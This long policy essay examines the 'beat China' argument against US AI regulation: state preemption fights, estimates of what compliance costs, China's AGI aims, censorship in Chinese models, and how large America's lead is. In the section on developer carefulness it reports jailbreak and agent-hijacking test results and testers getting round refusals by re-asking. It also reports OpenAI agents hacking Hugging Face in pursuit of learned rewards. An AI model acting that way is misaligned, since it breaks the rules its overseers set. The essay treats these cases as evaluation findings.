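In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal AI rules that would override state ones. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's tax bill. Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote the ban. Under the new version, described in the committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, states could apply for a share of $500 million for AI projects if they stopped enforcing their restrictions on AI for ten years. The committee called this voluntary. It warned that America was at serious risk of "ceding its dominance" to China unless Congress acted soon, but it did not name a state law that was slowing anyone down.

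Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the proposed ban on nearly all state AI rules the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and even Cruz voted for removal. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that he blamed a list of people and groups, including China, who he said "hated the moratorium". The list did not include the Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the revolt, had talked about protecting children and musicians, which states had done but Congress had not. The ban would have covered those state laws too, although they have very little to do with how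 fast anyone can train a frontier model.

The supporters tried again that autumn. Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In November its advocacy arm began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, including 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week (Newsio, 2025). The arm is a nonprofit and does not have to disclose its donors (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). Congressional supporters also considered adding limits on state laws to the annual defense bill, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*.

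Congress passed no such law, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a year later, Colorado had replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on the suits against it. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had a bill to override state rules for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had reported their first draft in June. By November, Trahan wanted to let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Companies would then still face different rules in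 different states, which the moratorium's supporters had set out to end.

### A better version of the argument

The campaigns made the argument badly, but a good version exists. Testing, audits and legal review take money and skilled people, and sometimes delay a release. In an August letter to California, OpenAI (2025) argued that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey American state laws and will benefit if those laws burden their American competitors. This is partly right. A state can fine a company that has offices or customers there, but it has little power over a Chinese developer that puts an open-weight model online for anyone to download.

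The American lead is also short. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 in only four months, so a law that delayed American developers for that long could have erased the lead entirely. The more powerful someone expects AI to become, the more they should mind losing that lead to a dictatorship, so people who fear superintelligence can't dismiss this as a commercial worry.

Everything then depends on how much a particular rule would slow American developers down. The advocates seldom say.

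### Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how safety regulation would affect the race in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten. He starts with compute. He thinks America has ten times as much as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years.

He then estimates the cost of the safety laws under discussion: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. These mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he assumes a large company would spend $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least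 $25 billion to train, so testing would be at most 0.1 percent of that. People at AI companies told him that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

If training costs 2 percent more, the same budget buys a model about 2 percent smaller. Instead of a model 10 times as large as China's best, America can train one about 9.8 times as large (10 ÷ 1.02). If a tenfold lead is worth one to two years, as his figures imply, and each doubling of compute takes equally long, then a cost increase of *c* uses up a fraction log₁₀(1 + *c*) of that lead.

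| Added cost of training | Compute lead that remains | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 20 percent | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
| 100 percent | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The middle row shows what happens if Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten. The last row shows roughly the case that he concedes could tip a close race, in which ten separate rules each add 10 percent.

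The estimate is persuasive for the laws it covers, but it does not cover SB 1047, which had a much lower threshold. For a model that cost $100 million to train, $25 million of testing would equal a quarter of the training cost, even before multiplying the $25 million by ten to account for delay and complexity. A smaller developer might manage with cheaper tests, but Andreessen Horowitz had reason to worry about companies just over the threshold.

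The effect of a delay is also harder to estimate than Alexander's method suggests. If a law holds back a finished model for two months, the company can't recover that time by spending more. But it can use the model internally and train the next one while it waits, so its research need not stop. A tenfold lead in compute may also matter less than he thinks, since Stanford found the best American and Chinese models nearly level in March 2026. But even if the real lead is only four months, three to six days is at most a twentieth of it.

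Two other policies could change the result much more, and the first is regulation of the people who use AI. Colorado's 2024 law, in its original form, required schools, hospitals and businesses that made decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination, notify everyone affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks China is most likely to win by using AI in factories, drones and public services, and he worries that rules like Colorado's would keep small American organizations from using it at all, which no compute advantage would make up for.

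The second is chip exports. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington allowed the chip sales to China that it was then considering, America would add only about twice as much. On the same scale as the table, a fall from 10 times to 2 would shorten America's lead by eight to seventeen months, while the safety laws would shorten it by a few days. Anyone who opposes those laws because they would help China should therefore oppose the chip sales far more strongly. David Sacks opposed the laws but favored selling chips, on the theory that this would keep China dependent on American technology. To justify the sales, that dependence would have to be worth more than a year's lead.

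Alexander even doubts that the safety laws would slow America relative to China. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect their models from theft, and better protection would keep out Chinese spies. A small rule now might also prevent the panic that would follow an AI disaster and could lead to far heavier rules. These effects are plausible, though he doesn't measure them.

### Mutually assured deregulation

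Alexander accepts the race and argues that safety requires little sacrifice. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that giving up safety would be a mistake even if keeping it required a large one. He rejects three assumptions that the national security case for deregulation depends on: that speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that a faster country is a safer one. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safeguards for a lead may soon lose the lead as well.

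His second point, that good rules often speed up innovation, is less secure. He credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD, but a research review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That finding supports the claim that rules cost little, which is enough for his argument, but it doesn't show that they pay for themselves.

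The third point is his main argument. He expects that without rules on disclosure and liability, cyberattacks and automated propaganda will increase in the near term. Later, models could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, and those groups would face fewer obstacles without model testing and checks on synthetic DNA orders. Later still, countries racing to be first would deploy AGI they could not control. Each country that drops its safeguards also endangers the other, because pathogens and malicious software can cross borders.

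The best reply uses Abiri's own evidence. If AI abilities spread between countries in months, a safeguard that binds only American developers will protect Americans for only months. A terrorist who can't get help from an American model can wait for a Chinese open-weight model without the safeguard. Meanwhile, the American developer has had the burden of complying. Abiri himself quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's leniency may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over American ones.

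This is a strong argument against rules on models, but not against some of the other rules Abiri wants to keep. A laboratory that checks DNA orders can stop an attacker whichever country's model the attacker used. Even a few months' protection can help if people use the time to fix vulnerable software. For dangers that come from the models themselves, the argument is a reason to want China to adopt similar rules, and America would be poorly placed to ask for them if it dropped its own.

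Chinese companies would escape American rules, but they already have rules of their own. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers of services offered to the public to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". AI Now also cites a growing body of Chinese data protection law to counter the common claim that companies there can do as they like with personal data. These rules place a burden on Chinese developers that American developers don't share, though making a chatbot avoid forbidden political subjects doesn't make it harder for a terrorist to misuse. The race has also influenced Chinese regulation. Before issuing the 2023 rules, the Chinese government dropped a plan to make every service obtain a license in advance.

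### Who gains from which version

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Speakers invoke China to support different policies, and they benefit from doing so in different ways.

| Speaker | What America should do to beat China | What the speaker stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Speed up data centers, loosen copyright limits on training data, override state laws | Cheaper training and fewer legal duties |
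| Anthropic | Tighten chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Sell chips widely, including to China | Revenue |
| Palantir, Scale AI | Spend more on military AI | Contracts |
| Meta, through American Edge | Avoid "anti-innovation" laws | Freedom from antitrust and AI rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Reject bills like SB 1047 | Higher value for its stakes in nearly 100 AI firms |

According to Transformer, OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House mention China more than 30 times and connect every policy to it. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

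The critics also have ties. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has close links with Anthropic and paid for work at think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy. Alexander writes as a supporter of the AI safety movement. Almost everyone in this debate has such ties, and they are not enough to refute an argument.

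A speaker's interest in a policy affects how much their opinion of it counts as evidence. Nvidia would call export controls misguided whether or not they were, so a listener learns very little when it does. Anthropic's support for the controls is weak evidence for the same reason, though turning away Chinese-owned customers at its own expense is a better sign that it means what it says. But Nvidia's claim that the controls help Huawei can be checked against Huawei's sales and chips. A speaker's interest is a reason to check such claims, and especially to look for what the speaker had most reason to leave out, which for opponents of regulation is usually the size of the burden.

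Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against SB 1047 shows why claims have to be checked even when the speaker's financial interest is known. The firm said in August 2024 that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up, and within six months DeepSeek had shown that it was right. The firm had the same money at stake when it said the bill would make developers prove that their models couldn't possibly do harm, but the text of the bill shows that this was wrong.

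## 2025 and 2026: checking what the appeals say about China

Race appeals depend on factual claims about China. Speakers say or imply that China is racing to AGI, that its AI carries authoritarian values, that its developers are careless, and that America's lead is small enough to lose. Any of these claims could be true without the others. By late 2026 there was much evidence on all four, and Anthropic cited some of it in a paper about 2028.

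### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about race talk in 2018. In a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a fiction that China and America are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. He writes, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that the stronger versions of this story are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West" and don't match how people in China talk about AI. He adds that many of its leading promoters benefit from it, through investments or lighter rules. He also fears that the story could come true because people believe it.

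People who profit from telling a story may still be telling the truth, so his case depends on what China is doing. In August 2025 the Chinese government announced its AI+ initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI. The plan is meant to get AI adopted across industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the Party's leaders take an instrumental view of technology, asking what it can do for their goals "five years from now". Graham Webster of Stanford sees little in China of the American "heroic narrative" in which one lab reaches AGI and humanity enters a new era.

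The absence of "AGI" from China's "AI+" policy document is weaker evidence of Beijing's priorities than it looks. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke notes that the document doesn't mention chips either. Beijing plainly cares about chips, and Gong said the omissions didn't mean the government failed to understand the importance of chips or AGI.

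AGI did appear in a national plan seven months later. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides Chinese policy through 2030, includes a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

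Readers disagree about what those few words mean. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a commenter on the post noted that it has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the milder translation was safe in 2017 but no longer is, because the new plan treats the term as separate from general-purpose large models. This is a good argument about the translation, but the government has probably not chosen a path yet if it is still writing "explore development paths".

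Specialists also disagreed about the rest of the plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He noted military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and thought the plan strikingly similar to the White House's own. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields. But Caixin Global's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". These readings are compatible, since a government can want AI in every factory without expecting it to transform civilization.

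The government's use of its chips would be better evidence. Training a frontier model takes many chips at once, so a state racing to AGI would probably concentrate them. Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan calls for a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that its purpose is to send work to data centers with spare capacity. That would help ordinary users more than developers training giant models. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in the same forum that the plan also mentions exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters. Building those and giving them to one developer would be much stronger evidence of a race than half a sentence about AGI.

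Chinese companies state their aims more plainly. The head of Alibaba, Wu Yongming, has called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that he is pursuing AGI and that research comes before quick profits. In an unconfirmed transcript of one investor meeting, translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek's next model should first of all help the company build the one after it, which he calls "the fastest route to AGI". Leopold Aschenbrenner expected American companies to use AI in the same way.

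A lack of money used to be a good reason to doubt such ambitions. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. But DeepSeek closed a $7 billion round in June 2026, and by October it was raising at least $12 billion more, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). American companies still spend far more, but the June round alone equaled more than half of the $12.4 billion in private AI investment that Stanford's 2026 index counted for all of China. A state fund for the AI industry backed the round. In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang says that the government "won't give me a single cent", though he may have meant grants.

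The Wire China has published both sides of this argument. Its 2025 article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* called the story of an AGI race "powerful, yet misleading". After the Chinese labs Moonshot and Zhipu released two strong models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in the summer of 2026, another of its articles said analysts had been wrong to infer from Beijing's interest in economic growth that Chinese labs weren't focused on the frontier. The Jamestown Foundation had already argued in 2025 that Beijing wanted both to spread AI through the economy and to reach AGI.

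Those who worry about China can also reply that its capabilities matter more than its intentions. If Chinese developers can build whatever American ones built a few months earlier, China will have AGI soon after America does, whatever its leaders wanted in 2026. But in that case China's pace depends on America's, so if America went faster, Chinese AGI would arrive sooner too.

The self-fulfilling race that Ó hÉigeartaigh fears may already be happening. The Information reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising outside money for the first time. But DeepSeek was reacting to an American model, not to American talk about China, so more careful language in Washington would not have prevented it.

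On this evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Their funding is growing fast, and some of it comes from the state. There is still no sign of a crash program run by the Chinese state. People who want an American Manhattan Project to answer a Chinese one have no more evidence of a Chinese project than the congressional commission had in 2024.

### Whether Chinese AI carries authoritarian values

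The best evidence is about how the Chinese state uses technology at home. In 2019 Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to feed a central database, and had a security company reverse-engineer it. The app flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity or didn't socialize with their neighbors. Many of its rules were simple. One flagged anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch is an advocacy group based in New York, but its findings came from the software itself and fit what Gregory Allen had heard from a general of the armed police.

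This confirms the fear of automated repression, but it also shows that such repression requires little AI. The Xinjiang police used a database and a list of rules, which an American lead in frontier models would not have prevented. Better AI could still make their work cheaper and more thorough by monitoring every call instead of the few that officers now check.

Chinese companies also sell surveillance tools abroad. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found that they had supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, while American companies had supplied it to 32. About half of the advanced democracies used such systems. Buying Chinese surveillance tools therefore doesn't necessarily turn a country into a police state, and governments that want a police state can sometimes get the tools from American companies. But Chinese exports do make repression easier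 for governments already inclined to it.

The claim that Chinese models carry the CCP's values is easier to test. Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton, who had no commercial interest in the result, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of them, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers, as one would expect from China's political rules for chatbots.

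CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models it tested. The ratio alone doesn't show how common these narratives were, since the rates could be 4 percent and 1 percent or 80 percent and 20 percent. CAISI is also less independent than the two professors. The White House ordered the tests in its AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests, so a large invented difference would be hard to hide.

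The American Edge Project is an advocacy group. Studies of chatbots support the claims about Chinese censorship in its 2025 advertisement, and evidence from Xinjiang supports the claims about oppression and control. Neither supports the conclusion that America should avoid regulating its own companies. Transformer reports that the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, has also claimed that Chinese propagandists are running a coordinated campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centers, but tests of chatbots' answers about Tiananmen Square provide no evidence for or against this.

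How much a model's censorship matters depends on who uses the model and for what. A student who asks DeepSeek about Chinese history may come away with a false account, but censorship will hardly affect a factory that uses the same model to sort invoices. Users can also change an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Few people will retrain a model themselves, so it is reasonable to fear that censorship will spread with Chinese models, though nobody has shown that using one makes a country less free.

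### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

CAISI's most quoted result is that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse it. CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by planting instructions where it will read them. Agents that used the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over their users' passwords.

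These differences are large enough that a company choosing a model to handle its email should take them seriously. But the comparison covers only one Chinese developer and models from 2025. It also covers only how the models behave, which is just part of how careful a developer is.

Later tests suggest that the problem did not end with DeepSeek's early models. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of how well leading open-weight models can hack. DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused to help, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published the same month, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write software that exploits security flaws. This test does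 not compare the two countries' safeguards, because the two institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

Part of the difference comes from the decision to release models openly. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. As UK AISI explains, the company permanently loses these options once people have downloaded the weights, and users can often undo the training that taught a model to refuse. Releasing a powerful model this way may itself be careless, but Chinese companies aren't the only ones to do it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, is also open-weight. Open release has benefits too. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can study its inner workings.

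The safety tests that developers run and publish are another measure of how careful they are. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group led by Max Tegmark that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded seven companies on safety. Anthropic got the best mark, a C+, and Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed. But xAI and Meta got only a D, so the winner of an American victory would not necessarily be a careful company. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 when its paper on the model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after R1 became available for anyone to download. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own evaluation of severe risks in both Chinese and American models that July, so some Chinese researchers were working on the problem.

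Carelessness is also more dangerous when a system is more capable, and American systems are more capable. In a simulated attack on a small company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. American developers have had failures too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident, and Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards they learned to seek in training. Good training in refusing malicious requests would not have prevented the hack, because no user had made one.

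The tests support the claim that leading Chinese models are easier to misuse. That is a reason to keep them away from sensitive work and to press Chinese developers for better safeguards, but a weaker reason for America to go faster. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and even with a lead, America could not recall a model that people have already downloaded. The tests also don't show that American developers would stay careful if they had to hurry.

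### How far ahead America is

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. Four months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. The two articles reflect different ways of measuring the lead, which probably didn't vanish and return.

Most estimates of the gap in months are fairly close together. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed ones released four to seven months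 earlier. That lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI also compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones and found an average gap of four months since January 2026, though that is not strictly a comparison between countries.

Estimates in points or percentages sound much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put it at around 3 percent. That month the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model, according to a report from South Korea, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (박, 2026). But a small gap in points can still represent months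 of progress, since a rival three points behind is six months behind if the leaders gain half a point a month.

The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five fields before seeing the results, and found a lag of eight months. The percentages below show the share of problems each model solved on six of those nine benchmarks.

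| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

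On the first three tests the Chinese model nearly keeps up, and it beats Opus in mathematics. On the last three it is far behind. When every model scores above 90 percent, a test can't show much difference between them. Developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, whereas CAISI kept PortBench private and the puzzles were only partly exposed. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is therefore more believable than DeepSeek's estimate of two months. CAISI works for a government that wants America to be ahead, but it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

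To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and problem difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a problem. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12 or 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the problems that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI weights the five fields equally. The gap would be much smaller if it counted only mathematics, and larger if it counted only hacking.

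Converting a gap in ability into months requires another choice. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. Suppose American models scored 95 in March and 108 in July, and a Chinese model scores 100 in December. The Chinese model is nine months behind if compared with the March model and five months behind if compared with the July one. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of about seven and a half months. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth trend, as CAISI does in its comparison over time.

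Two sound tests of Kimi K3 gave very different results. In the tests Axios cited of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A week later the British and American institutes tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41. In October, however, Artificial Analysis used a different test and ranked a DeepSeek model second in the world at cybersecurity.

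One possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and argues that the hacking results fit the accusation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with hacking, so a model distilled from them would have few good examples to learn from. But a company that had put little effort into hacking would get the same results. If distillation explains much of China's progress, Chinese developers could stay close behind as long as they have access to American models, but would struggle to pull ahead by copying.

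Scott Alexander estimated that America has a tenfold advantage in compute, but on his scale the seven-month gap that Epoch AI found would correspond to an advantage of only two to four times. Chinese developers may be getting more from each chip, or borrowing enough from American models to make up some of the difference. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes their shortage of compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though their engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. American companies may also use some of their extra compute to serve customers, which doesn't show up in a comparison of the best models.

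Chinese models have become more competitive on price. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for the same work. By the following spring, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. For people who think winning means supplying the world's AI, this may matter more than an eight-month lead in capability, because many customers don't need the best model.

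Most of the 2026 measurements are consistent with an American lead of four to eight months, wider on new and difficult tasks than on familiar tests. Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates" and the report that China had erased the lead were both exaggerations. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so America may be further ahead in unreleased ones. None of these measurements can show how much a seven-month lead is worth, which depends on how fast AI is improving.

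## January to August 2026: the free-society argument restated, and tested at home

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic argued that an American lead of a few months was too small. Its *2028* (2026), published on May 14, called for a lead of one to two years and is the fullest recent version of the free-society justification. Five days later Anthropic's lawyer asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn a Pentagon decision that treated the company as a security risk. The dispute had started because Anthropic would not let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that pick and attack targets on their own.

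### From human enforcers to a two-year lead

Anthropic first argues that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and punish everyone else, which has limited how far repression could go. It says powerful AI could do much of this work. In January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained why the limit matters in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be".

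Anthropic is right that AI could remove the protection provided by people's reluctance to carry out repression. That protection is weak. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, other officers led them instead. But even in Xinjiang, repression still depended on police officers, who had to go and investigate the people their app had flagged.

An American lead would not necessarily prevent automated repression in China. A government can watch its own citizens with a model that is a year or two old. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios, China gets the AI of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so the lead would delay such repression there by a year or two at most. Amodei conceded in January that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China". An American lead would mostly protect people in other countries that the CCP might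 overpower or sell its systems to.

Anthropic's next premise is that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for using it. Anthropic gives no historical example, and the internet counts against its case. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington who is not dovish on China, points out that American engineers designed the internet to resist central control. The CCP turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship and then exported the methods. Drexel concludes that a technology does not keep its inventors' values unless somebody works to preserve them.

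The military premise has better evidence. In April Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic says, the CCP could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Instead the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This shows that a lead of even a few months can be useful if defenders get the model first. But Anthropic goes too far when it says that a government can put any new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". That may be true of hacking, but an army can't use a model that coordinates drone swarms until it has built the drones.

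### Getting from seven months to twenty-four

America's measured lead is much shorter than the one to two years that Scott Alexander expected from its advantage in compute. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers get around export controls by smuggling chips and renting computers abroad, and make up the rest of the gap through distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. American law allows this because it restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use.

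Anthropic argues that if America closed these routes, China would have to rely on its own chips. According to one forecast it cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to another analysis, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls were stronger. Anthropic expects the lead to grow, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and because AI models increasingly help to build their successors.

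The target is ambitious. If China starts seven months behind, it will be 12 months behind after two years if it makes 19 months' worth of American progress in that time, or about 80 percent of the American pace. It will be 24 months behind if it makes only seven months' worth, or less than 30 percent. A 12-month gap is plausible if the controls work. A 24-month gap would require Chinese progress to slow drastically, though Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023. Anthropic can reply that they did so through copying and smuggling, but nobody knows how much of the progress came from these and how much came from China's talent, which Anthropic also calls "world-class".

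### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic presents the choice as two scenarios.

| | America tightens its controls | America leaves or loosens them |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | America leads by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing | China is a few months behind |
| Chips | Chinese chipmakers stay years behind, and smuggling gets harder | Smuggling, foreign data centers and licensed sales all supply China |
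| Hacking | Democracies repair their systems first | Chinese hackers get into infrastructure in most countries |
| World market | Chinese companies sell to a narrow group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba spread quickly, especially in poorer countries |
| Rules and norms | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

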